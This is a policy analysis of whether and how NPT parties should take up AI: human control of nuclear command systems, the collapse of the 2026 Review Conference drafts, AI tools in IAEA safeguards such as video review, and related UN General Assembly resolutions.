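Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, was responding to people at the Geneva session who had suggested that AI might revive nuclear diplomacy, because governments that disagree about almost everything else share an interest in avoiding an AI accident. She called the demand for more dialogue "seemingly unanimous". The Chair's summary of the session does not support that claim, though she may have been including what experts said outside the formal meetings.

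Her main objection is issue linkage, refusing to deal with one question until the other side gives way on another. Her example is Russia, which has repeatedly turned down arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine, saying it cannot separate issues that affect strategic stability.

The same could happen with AI in command systems. Suppose a government fears a first strike that would destroy its missiles on the ground, and wants AI to speed up its warning system so it could launch them in time. If other parties asked it to limit that software, it could reply that its rivals should first give up the weapons that make the speed necessary. The rivals would probably find that much harder than talking about software. The parties would then make no progress on AI, and the older dispute about missiles would become harder to resolve.

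Rand also worries that vague speeches making AI sound revolutionary could add to the hype, make governments more apprehensive and encourage them to race. Governments trying to lead in AI might also see general talk of limits as an attempt to hold them back. This part of the argument is weaker because she gives no example of diplomats' speeches having these effects. Military planners have many other reasons to want AI, and a few hours of statements in Geneva seem unlikely to add much to their interest.

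Before bringing AI into official nuclear talks, she wants policymakers to settle which forum to use, which topics to discuss and who should take part.

She prefers a new forum devoted to AI, whose findings could later feed into NPT meetings. Her model is the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which grew out of a review conference of another treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A standing item would instead start the discussion in the deadlocked NPT meetings. But her model is not very encouraging either, since she acknowledges that the group has still not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

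She recommends discussing narrow technical uses, such as software that searches satellite images for treaty violations, before anything as contentious as command and control. An item called simply "artificial intelligence" would be too broad by this standard unless the parties chose a narrower question for each session.

She wants technical experts to attend and diplomats to get some basic training beforehand. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the American National Security Council, gives this some support in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript. He admits that he can't keep up with a colleague who works on AI when they discuss what it can do for nuclear policy, and he thinks the same is true of many people in his field.

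### What the nuclear-weapon states have said about human control

The parties would have less to bargain over if the five nuclear-weapon states already agreed on what AI may do. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, finds a "broad but loose consensus" among the five. All of them have said publicly that humans should stay in control, but their statements differ in what they cover.

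| State | Main statements | Do they cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022: human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. 2026 national report: a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| United Kingdom | The same 2022 commitment, plus "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI | Yes |
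| France | The same 2022 commitment, which its national report before the 2026 conference cites | Yes |
| China | 2024, with the United States: human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". 2025: human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Not explicitly |
| Russia | 2026 national report: human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Possibly |

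The word "informing" makes the biggest difference, because it means the 2022 commitment requires a person to be involved in the critical steps that produce a warning or a list of options, as well as in the order to fire. Vaddi, who was in government when the American and Chinese presidents made their narrower statement, calls that statement much simpler and less expansive than the American policy and says he would not describe it as an agreement.

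China has since become less specific. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that China's November 2025 arms control white paper returned to the phrase "relevant weapons systems", which China had used at the United Nations in 2021. If the phrase includes nuclear weapons, it would cover more than the decision to use them, but China has not said which systems are relevant.

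*Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the Russian national report written shortly before the Review Conference, describes Russia's statement as the first known Russian statement of its kind and expresses hope that it might lead to agreement. The statement's phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to cover early warning. But a government could say that human judgment was decisive even if the people involved relied entirely on software for their information.

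American wording is not fully consistent either. The 2026 report omits the words "all actions critical to", so read strictly, it might require only one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming existing policy, which is the more likely reading. The fact sheet also quotes a law in which Congress asked for "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions, but that passage does not mention informing those decisions.

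Even the word "decision" is ambiguous. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, argues on ChinaTalk that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects people to delegate many later decisions, some perhaps to AI. Vaddi imagines a president approving a whole strike plan, which autonomous weapons then carry out without further approval. He stresses that the United States has no such nuclear delivery systems. If it did, it could say that a human had made the decision, and another government could object that nobody had approved the individual strikes.

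McGuire also thinks it is "profoundly wrong" to read the American policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. He expects AI to be used throughout, including in early warning. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission. The African Group's 2025 objection to any AI in the management of nuclear weapons therefore conflicts with what the United States is already doing.

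Governments that endorse human control in their own statements can also oppose another government's text on it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Mexico, on AI in nuclear command and control. Kimball quotes its request that nuclear-weapon states publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over command systems that use AI. Elbahtimy reports in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the resolution. Three of those four had made the broad commitment of 2022. They may have objected to having to put the principle into practice, or to other governments telling them how.

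### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia set out a more general objection in December 2024, when it commented on a UN resolution about AI in the military domain. It called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed writing several popular terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association's list of these terms includes "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "predictability" and "explainability".

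Russia has a point. A duty officer might have two minutes to confirm an attack warning and see only the software's output. One government might call the officer's control meaningful because he or she can refuse to pass the warning on, while another might call it meaningless because the officer has no independent evidence for refusing. If both governments had signed a text promising "meaningful human control", each could accuse the other of bad faith.

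The American phrase "human in the loop" has a similar problem. The definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 requires a person to select and authorise the specific targets that a weapon engages. That works for a drone, but it does not specify what a person has to do when a computer combines radar and satellite data for a president.

Russia's objection is harder to defend as a reason for avoiding the subject, because governments can only agree on definitions by discussing them. Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is also no clearer than the terms it rejects. Saalman records that China's foreign ministry has called for military AI to be traceable and predictable, and both ideas are on Russia's list, so this is not simply a dispute between Russia and the West. A standing item would give the parties time to work on definitions, but it would also give Russia, or any other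 sceptical government, regular chances to argue that the wording was not ready.

### Could AI safety take the place of disarmament?

Many non-nuclear-weapon states worry instead that the nuclear-weapon states will offer to manage their weapons more safely and expect credit for it under Article VI. A promise of human control would suit this purpose well, because it sounds important and a government could make it while enlarging its arsenal. The 2022 sponsors themselves said that the promise required no change of policy.

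The New Agenda Coalition, six countries that campaign for disarmament, raised the broader problem at the 2026 conference. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that early drafts treated risk reduction as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, while the final draft spoke of "strategic risk reduction". The coalition objected that this "opened the door for more conditionalities". It feared that the nuclear-weapon states would put off disarmament until they judged their relations with one another stable enough.

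Rauf reports that Mexico, a member of the coalition, said dialogue among nuclear-armed states was not disarmament, and that calling for it might "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons". He also quotes the American closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Non-nuclear-weapon states that heard this had good reason to doubt that a pledge on AI would lead to anything further.

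Yet the governments that worry about substitution are often the ones asking for action on AI. Mexico sponsored the General Assembly resolution. In the 2026 general debate, according to WILPF, Brazil argued that governments should not wait for better international conditions before disarming, and Costa Rica called progress on disarmament a condition for sustaining the non-proliferation regime. Both had raised AI at the 2025 preparatory session. *Messages from Moscow* reports that Brazil, the New Agenda Coalition and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, all called for human control in working papers for the 2026 conference. In their papers, the coalition and the movement also rejected preconditions for disarmament. They want action on both AI and disarmament, so they would probably accept an AI item in addition to the disarmament debate but resist one that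 took time away from it.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, links AI to arms control but would not delay work on either until the other is settled. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an expert body on their use of AI in command systems, and the five nuclear-weapon states to freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. He thinks the freeze could reduce tensions and so make talks about AI easier.

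In 2026, the nuclear-weapon states did not offer AI language in exchange for softer wording on disarmament. Viet removed the reference to human control from the same drafts in which he weakened the disarmament commitments. Such an exchange could still happen in future, especially if the five states come to see an AI pledge as the easiest concession they can make.

### Did linkage happen in 2026?

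Readers can check Rand's warning against the record of the 2026 conference by looking for a government that demanded a concession on another subject before it would discuss AI in command systems, and for a dispute over AI that made it harder to agree on the rest of the document.

There is little sign of the second, since AI was not among the reported causes of the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that if the dispute over Iran had not caused the failure, another, such as the one over North Korea, might have. But Viet had already cut the passage on human control, so nobody found out whether Russia would have rejected the document over it or given way.

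There is also little evidence that any state demanded concessions. Sethi and Samudra report that the language on human control had unusually broad support, with the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland all endorsing some version. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the text was dropped. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations". This would be the kind of linkage Rand feared, but they infer it from the refusal and mention nothing that Russia or another state asked for in return.

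Russia might have objected for a simpler reason. It might have thought that its national report already said enough, or it might have disliked the wording. It is less likely to have objected because it felt left out, since Rev. 1 welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on human control, and Russia had made one by then.

Russia's general position on risk reduction is better evidence for Rand's argument. *Messages from Moscow* says that Russia, in its report, ties such measures to the wider security situation, claims they cannot achieve much at present, and refuses to pursue them within the group of five. The conference drafts treated AI in command systems as part of nuclear risk reduction. If Russia applies the same reasoning to AI, it will not negotiate on it until its relations with the West improve, whatever the wording. Even so, Russia made its statement on human judgment without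 publicly asking for anything in return, which suggests that governments can sometimes take steps on their own that they refuse to negotiate.

The parties also link largely unrelated subjects when they negotiate. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), a transcript of the open meeting on the afternoon of 18 May, records an argument about a paragraph on nuclear sharing. Belgium pointed out that the draft left out other contested matters, such as the secretive build-up of nuclear arsenals, and suggested cutting the passage on sharing too. China said it had wanted to call for the withdrawal of all nuclear weapons stationed abroad, but would not insist. Delegates got past the preamble that day, but Viet complained that 85 paragraphs remained.

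In such a negotiation, negotiators can drop a paragraph without trading it for anything. Elbahtimy notes that the draft that omitted the language on human control also omitted a paragraph expressing "grave concern" about the safety of civilian nuclear facilities in Ukraine.

The wording has also faced difficulties outside the NPT. Kimball reports that the American-led political declaration on military AI originally asked governments to maintain human control over decisions on nuclear use, but that the current version does not. He does not say why. Together with the opposition to the General Assembly resolution, this change suggests that some nuclear-armed states are reluctant to accept shared commitments on the subject in any forum, and that disputes within the review process only partly explain the difficulties there.

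So the 2026 conference supports a modest version of the warning, that wording on AI is vulnerable to disputes and compromises that have little to do with AI when the parties negotiate one document by consensus. The conference did not show that discussing AI makes those disputes worse, and it was not a test of a standing item, because there was none.

If a government proposed an AI item for the next cycle, any party could withhold agreement to the agenda until it got something else, such as more time for the Middle East or the removal of another item. The agenda disputes of 2005 and 2007 show that adoption of the agenda can already be held up. Once the parties had adopted the item, there would be less to block as long as they only discussed it. The risk would return when a chair tried to turn the discussion into agreed recommendations.

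Procedural changes can also provoke this kind of dispute. After the 2026 conference failed to agree on substance, Viet asked the parties to adopt at least some measures to strengthen the review process. Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked those as well. A standing item would also be a procedural change, on a subject that at least one of the three has resisted.

### Has leaving out hard subjects helped?

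Supporters of an AI item can reply that caution has not produced agreement either. Even before the latest failure, Alvira (2026) noted the long gap since the last agreement in 2010, and the final drafts of 2022 and 2026 contained little or nothing about AI. The European Leadership Network sees the stalled debate as a reason to take up emerging technologies.

The causes of the failures partly support this reply. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue: a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, the war in Ukraine, and Iran, respectively. Leaving out AI would not have settled any of these issues.

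Cutting contested passages may remove objections, but it also gives the governments that wanted those passages less reason to fight for the document. Dozens of states had supported the call for human control, but by the last day the text contained nothing on it. Wan (2026) argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that blaming the failure on the reference to Iran hides the shortcomings of the draft itself.

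Linking issues can even help the parties agree. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes the treaty as a bargain of connected obligations, and the 1995 deal that made it permanent was also a package. A future package could include AI. For example, non-nuclear-weapon states might accept a modest pledge on human control if the nuclear-weapon states agreed to publicly answer questions about their arsenals.

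But the parties' failure to reach consensus since 2010, even with AI left out, does not show that adding it would be harmless. A conference that can fail over one sentence on Iran could also fail over one on human control, and the parties came closer to testing that in 2026 than before.

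## Could the parties begin with AI in safeguards and civilian nuclear power?

The parties could put off a dispute over human control by starting with uses of AI that few governments oppose. Alvira calls this "depoliticising" AI. She expects the nuclear-weapon states to resist detailed talks on command and control, so she would begin with how AI can help the IAEA's inspectors. She concedes that AI is political and does not expect governments to forget their differences. She would choose narrow technical uses that delegates can keep separate from their wider disputes, and move on to harder subjects if governments become willing.

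The 2025 preparatory session gave her some grounds for this. China opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in the draft recommendations because it had no agreed definition. El Salvador and several others asked for more attention to AI's benefits, and the Chair's revised draft mentioned "opportunities" as well as risks. Similarly, in 2026 Viet cut human control from his drafts but kept a phrase about risks and benefits to the end. The parties seem to agree more easily on wording about benefits, perhaps because it requires little of them.

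For the 2026 conference, Alvira wanted the President to consider holding sessions on the benefits of AI, with a presentation by the IAEA. She also wanted the parties to commit to supporting the agency's use of AI. In their commentary for the European Leadership Network, Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, similarly suggested that France, the United Kingdom and the United States form an informal coalition with the Vienna Group of Ten, a set of mostly Western states that write joint papers on safeguards and nuclear safety.

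The coalition would call for a technical dialogue on AI and verification at the conference. It would also lead the creation of an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" under the Peaceful Uses Initiative, through which governments voluntarily fund the IAEA's civilian projects. The centre would offer power plant operators in developing countries training, joint research and help with regulation.

Neither proposal needs a standing item, since items 16(c) and 16(d) of the 2026 agenda already covered safeguards and peaceful uses.

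### How inspectors use AI

The IAEA has more data than its staff can easily examine. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). In 2017 it bought only 556 images (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, 2024).

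To find new construction, analysts compare two satellite images of the same site taken at different times. Software can make the first comparison by matching pixels or objects in the two images and marking the differences. An analyst then decides whether a new building fits what the government has declared. Parada and colleagues point out that such software is hard to train, because there are few historical examples of secret nuclear sites and experts have to label the images by hand. A government could also use AI to forge an image, either to hide its own site or to incriminate a rival, although forgery does not require AI. A Swedish state agency once hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by covering it with trees and fields.

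Analysts also search scientific papers, news and trade records for signs of undeclared work. A program collects material from the web, and analysts review and tag it. Their keyword searches find only documents that contain the search terms, so a search for "enrichment" would miss a paper on centrifuge rotors that never used the word. The IAEA has built prototypes that rank documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle.

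The IAEA Director General's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports progress in using machine learning for this work but gives no figures. The safeguards department also has a chatbot, which runs offline to protect data. Its stated purpose is administrative support, so it is not evidence that language models are used to assess states.

The fourth use is verifying spent fuel, which gives off a faint blue glow under water. The Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device, a small craft, moves across the surface of a storage pond and records the glow, so inspectors can verify the fuel while spending less time near the radiation. The IAEA authorised it between July 2024 and June 2025. Alvira lists it among her examples of AI, but the IAEA describes it as "partly autonomous" and does not mention AI.

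### From 700 events to 11

Video review is the clearest example of how inspectors divide the work with software. Cameras record what happens inside a plant between inspections, and someone has to check the footage against what the operator declared. In the European Union, inspectors from Euratom, the EU's safeguards authority, do this in a review room in Luxembourg.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Next Generation Model Trainer, a tool that European Commission scientists built. Ready-made models do not recognise the objects that matter in a nuclear plant, which differ from one plant to the next. The team therefore trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, such as the hatch through which spent fuel leaves.

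A general vision model, already trained on other images, converts each picture into numbers that describe its content. A small classifier uses those numbers to sort pictures into relevant and irrelevant ones. To train the classifier, the tool selects the most informative pictures, an inspector labels them, and the tool extends those labels to similar pictures. The trained classifier then goes through months of footage and marks the periods when something relevant may have happened. The inspector watches those periods, compares them with the operator's declaration, and decides whether anything needs explaining.

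The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, reports that in one example the tool reduced the events for close review over six months from 700 to 11 (*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?*, 2026). The centre states that the tool still spots "everything that matters", but gives no rate of missed events.

The missing number is the more important one. If the software marks a harmless event, an inspector wastes a few minutes watching a crane move an empty container. If it misses a relevant one, fuel could leave the building without anyone watching the footage. Suppose that 10 of the 700 events were relevant:

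| Invented example | Events the inspector watches | Relevant events found | Cut in workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 11 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| Tool that misses one event | 11 | 9 of 10 | 98% |
| Cautious tool | 70 | 10 of 10 | 90% |

The first two tools save the same amount of work, so the size of the saving does not show how safe a tool is. An inspectorate should prefer the cautious tool to the second one, even though inspectors using it would have to watch six times as many events.

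Showing that a tool rarely misses relevant events also requires many of them. A tool that found all ten relevant events in a trial could still have a miss rate of up to 26%, with 95% confidence. After 300 such events without a miss, the upper limit would fall to about 1%. A single camera may take years to record that many. Because each camera has its own model, good results at one plant are only weak evidence about another.

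Inspectors could spot-check the events the software discards. If they watched a random 50 of the 689 discarded events, they would still save 91% of the work, but if the software had missed one event, they would have only a 7% chance of seeing it. Safeguards other than cameras offer better protection. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, and a broken seal or a missing fuel assembly could reveal what the video review had overlooked.

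The IAEA is adopting this technology slowly. By mid-2025 it had authorised deep-learning video review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it planned to add the European tool to its own review software. An American laboratory is testing another approach, in which inspectors type a description of what they want to find. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at a training exercise liked this feature, which suggests that it is convenient but does not show how much the search would miss.

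### Civilian nuclear power and unequal access

Developing countries could argue that the sharing of civilian nuclear technology promised in Article IV should now include AI. Most of Schiff and Ashtakala's examples come from countries with large nuclear industries. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, Électricité de France and two American laboratories use AI to support reactor design, diagnose mechanical faults and handle regulatory paperwork.

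Regulators are also learning together through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly wealthy states. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that one of the agency's projects has examined using AI to monitor power plants in real time. A country planning its first reactor would probably benefit more from that experience than most of the agency's members.

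The proposed AI-Nuclear Safety Center would address part of this gap. But only about 30 countries operate nuclear power plants, and most developing countries have none. They are more likely to use nuclear technology in hospitals, farming and water management, so a centre for plant operators would offer them little. Its sponsors could make it more useful to these countries by including medical imaging or crop research.

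Another route is to make the IAEA's existing knowledge easier to use. The agency has signed an agreement with a Californian start-up to improve access to its unclassified information and spread AI tools trained on it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*. Whether this helps poorer countries will depend on the tools' price and the languages they support. Delegates could ask about both under item 16(d).

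### Are these subjects less political?

Safeguards and civilian nuclear power are less political than nuclear command, but safeguards have lately been among the treaty's most bitterly disputed subjects. The Director General of the IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran that February. A separate text for the Board (IAEA, 2026) refers to "a large amount of high enriched uranium" in Iran that inspectors have been unable to verify. Better software would not restore the inspectors' access. The 2026 Review Conference failed chiefly over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, so a paragraph praising AI for catching violations could easily have become part of that dispute.

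Confidentiality is a more routine difficulty. Safeguards cameras film the inside of working plants, so governments and companies want to know who sees the images. The European method helps here because each plant's images are needed only to train that plant's models. A model trained on images from many countries might perform better, but each government would want proof that others could not extract its data. Alvira adds that the IAEA would have to protect the data when it retires a model. Allison and Herzog warn that promising detection software may go unused for years because of sovereignty concerns, commercial secrecy and the time needed to validate it.

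Governments may also reject findings that nobody can explain. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary based on an expert webinar, reports that states have been reluctant to let the IAEA use open-source data or "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning is hidden. The need for an explanation depends on how the software is used. An inspector who receives a video alert can show the clip to the operator, so it hardly matters why the software flagged it. A program that ranks documents is harder to defend. If it kept directing analysts to one country's scientists, that country could complain of discrimination, and the analysts might not be able to show that the ranking was fair.

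IAEA staff and outside experts discussed these problems at a workshop in January 2025. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. It also describes hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, as unavoidable in current generative AI. The experts saw merit in smaller, more transparent models for tasks such as sorting text. These limits are sensible, but a workshop summary does not bind the agency.

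Keeping a human in charge also leaves open who is to blame for a mistake. An inspector who has watched 11 events can't vouch for the 689 that the software discarded. If one of those turned out to be a diversion, responsibility might lie with the inspector, the agency that approved the software, or the developers, who may work for another government.

The objection most likely to stop Alvira's proposal is that it is unfair. She acknowledges that many non-nuclear-weapon states are wary of strengthening non-proliferation while disarmament is stalled, much as they fear that risk reduction will replace disarmament. Article III makes the imbalance worse because it requires safeguards only of non-nuclear-weapon states, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept some inspections voluntarily. Better inspection software would therefore mostly tighten monitoring of countries that have kept their promise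 not to build nuclear weapons.

Supporters can reply that non-nuclear-weapon states gain most from knowing that their neighbours are not secretly building weapons, and that faster video review could reduce the demands on plant operators. Both points are fair, but they are unlikely to satisfy a government that has waited decades for progress under Article VI. It would also notice that the coalition Schiff and Ashtakala propose includes three nuclear-weapon states and no developing country.

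### Is the IAEA already doing this work?

Much of the technical discussion already happens at the IAEA. Its General Conference asks the Director General for a report on safeguards every year, and the 2025 report described the new video software and the spent-fuel robot. The agency held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025 and made innovation a theme of its safeguards symposium in November 2026, which drew about 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) also announced an initiative by the safeguards department to find uses for AI and write rules for them.

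Rivals already cooperate there. The department lists support programmes from 23 states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and from the European Commission. Russia and Germany provided staff who helped with the January 2025 workshop, despite the war in Ukraine. This cooperation is better evidence for Alvira's view of technical work than anything from the review process, but also a reason to leave that work where it is. South Africa is the only African country on the list, so many NPT parties have little part in developing the tools that inspectors may use on their territory.

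The NPT parties could contribute political support and money. The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but relies heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new capabilities. It lists 17 of these capabilities as its highest priorities for outside help, including AI tools for analysis and staff training in AI. It would be useful for the parties to encourage such contributions in a paragraph of an outcome document, and they could do so without debating the technology every year.

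A short IAEA briefing at each preparatory session might also be worthwhile, especially for governments that do not follow the agency's technical meetings. The agency could give delegates something specific to discuss by reporting how many events its software missed in testing and which countries helped develop it.

### What happened with disarmament verification

Alvira also hopes that technical talks will prepare the way for harder ones. She cites Kim Westerich-Fellner, who argued in 2024 that disarmament verification gives states a less contested subject on which to find common ground. Such verification confirms that a state has dismantled its warheads without letting inspectors learn how to build one. Westerich-Fellner described its potential to improve NPT policymaking but did not show that it has done so.

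The Stockholm Initiative went further in 2025, writing that this work had "already demonstrated" how emerging technologies can make disarmament more transparent and easier to verify, but it gave no example. Alvira repeats the claim but replaces "emerging technologies" with "AI", which makes the evidence for AI look stronger than it is.

These talks have a mixed history. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed ways to inspect material from weapons without exposing secret designs. They also drafted a model agreement, which the two governments never put into effect. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project to practise inspections on a mock weapon, so that a non-nuclear-weapon state could take part without learning real secrets. An American-backed partnership of more than 25 countries has worked on the subject since 2014, and two United Nations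 expert groups agreed on reports in 2019 and 2023.

Technical cooperation can therefore survive bad political relations, and it has given non-nuclear-weapon states some expertise in a field that once belonged only to the nuclear powers. But no nuclear-weapon state has let international inspectors verify the dismantling of its warheads. The first of these projects produced workable methods more than 20 years ago, so a lack of technical preparation was probably not the main obstacle. Alvira says that progress on the harder subjects depends on political will, and in this case the technical work did not create it.

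Discussing AI in safeguards may also be poor preparation for talks about nuclear command. An inspector can take days over 11 video clips and then visit the plant, while a duty officer may have only minutes to judge a warning. Delegates could still get into the habit of asking how often software misses something and what independent evidence its users have. Practising on the IAEA's video tools would help them question a nuclear-weapon state about its early-warning system.

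Delegates who want to start with technical uses could answer the fairness objection more easily if they took up safeguards and disarmament verification together. The nuclear-weapon states would then have to discuss how AI might help others inspect their weapons, and their response would be a good test of whether they regard technical talks as a first step or a substitute.

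## Would another forum handle AI and nuclear weapons better?

In December 2025, less than six months before the NPT conference broke down, the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems. The resolution needed only a majority vote, and it passed even though four of the five nuclear-weapon states voted no and China abstained. Where the nuclear-armed states have to agree, they have so far accepted at most a few short statements of principle. A government that wants to take AI to another forum therefore has to decide whether it cares more about what a text says or about whether the nuclear-armed states accept it.

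### Resolution 80/23

Mexico introduced the resolution, numbered 80/23. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly did four things:

- It demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons.
- It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, to confirm that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily.
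- It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in settings that include "meetings of parties to relevant treaties".
- It put the subject on its own provisional agenda for 2026, as a sub-item under "General and complete disarmament".

The demand goes further than the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents, because it covers whole systems as well as the decision to fire. The third point would include NPT meetings, although the text does not name them. The fourth gave AI in nuclear command its own agenda item, though only for one year. No NPT meeting has done this.

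The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents, which were four of the five nuclear-weapon states (Russia, the United States, France and the United Kingdom) along with North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France and the United Kingdom voted against the text although its preamble quoted their promise of human control.

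First Committee delegates voted separately on the agenda line. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the result as 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. In the NPT review process, a single determined opponent could have kept the item off the agenda.

The NPT's written rules would have allowed a similar result. If the 131 states at the 2026 conference had split in the same proportions as the Assembly, about 90 would have voted for the text and seven against. That easily meets the two-thirds requirement in rule 28, and 90 is more than half of the participating states. The habit of consensus separates the two forums here more than the rules or the views of most governments do.

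Some of the opponents' objections would be easier to meet than others. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singaporean research school, reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. The preamble did mention benefits, but mainly for disarmament, such as better verification. Mexico could probably fix that by adding a sentence. Australia, which voted in favour, also wanted more balance, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan thought the text too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems.

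Russia's objection was more basic. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, Russia called the initiative "clearly premature" because states had no shared definition of AI or human control. It wanted the nuclear aspects of AI kept within wider talks on strategic stability, held primarily among states that have nuclear weapons. Because Russia rejected the forum, new wording would not satisfy it. Russia could make the same argument against an NPT item, since nearly all the treaty's parties lack nuclear weapons.

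The resolution is not binding, and there is little sign that it changed anyone's policy. One possible exception is Russia's 2026 statement on human judgment, which came a few months after the Assembly asked for such statements. But Russia opposed the resolution and made the statement in its national report to the NPT conference, so regular reporting to the other parties may have prompted it rather than the resolution.

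The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, took up nuclear weapons again in October 2026. India told the committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It is unclear from press coverage whether the committee also voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

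### Wider talks on military AI

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom were among its co-sponsors, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Russia and the United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The nuclear-weapon states were more divided over 80/58 than over 80/23, probably because it contained no specific requests about their nuclear forces.

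The American vote was a reversal, since the United States had supported the previous year's version, as Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In 2025 its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" for AI and said that settling the technology's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this with President Trump's call for the United States to win a "race" for dominance in AI. The objection could apply to almost any multilateral forum. Yet in May 2026 the United States was ready to accept the NPT draft, which still mentioned the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, so it does not reject all multilateral wording on the subject.

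Resolution 80/58 set up the three-day exchanges held in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss a 2025 report by Guterres. They were open to every UN member, as well as companies, academics and the Red Cross. Guterres had urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use, and had recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Only 31 states sent him views for the report, compared with 73 for a similar 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole.

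Nuclear weapons shared a short session with other subjects on UNODA's agenda for the exchanges, but delegates could also raise nuclear questions elsewhere, for example by bringing up "strategic systems" when discussing design and testing. The agenda also covered whether existing weapons treaties can cope with AI and what could be learned from the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but it did not name the NPT. It provided for closing remarks but no negotiated text, so such a meeting can help governments compare definitions but cannot produce a commitment.

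The summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, can produce texts more easily because each government decides whether to endorse the result, so a few opponents cannot block it. The 63 states that South Korea cited in 2025 backed human control this way at the 2024 Seoul summit. But the summits have no permanent schedule, and the third slipped from September 2025 to February 2026. Some governments told Guterres that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the work and undermine more inclusive talks.

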